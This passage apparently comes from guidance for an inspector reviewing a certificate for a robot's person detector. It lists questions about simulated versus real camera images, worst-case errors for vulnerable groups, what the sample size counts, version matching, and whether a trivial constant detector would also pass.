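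*What links the images to the robot's camera?* If the images are generated or simulated, she should ask for a comparison with new photographs taken by the same type of camera at the same height. The comparison should report the largest errors as well as the average, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and people in the dark. Without it, the certificate applies only to images from the generator or simulator.

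Anyone judging the claim needs to know whether the sample size counts images, encounters or people, because a million images may show only a thousand encounters with fifty people. They also need to know how many earlier versions failed the test, and whether the robot runs the version that was tested, including any anomaly check that can overrule the detector.

The inspector should check whether a detector that gives the same answer to every image would also earn the certificate. If it would, the inspector should ask what other evidence shows that the system is not such a detector.
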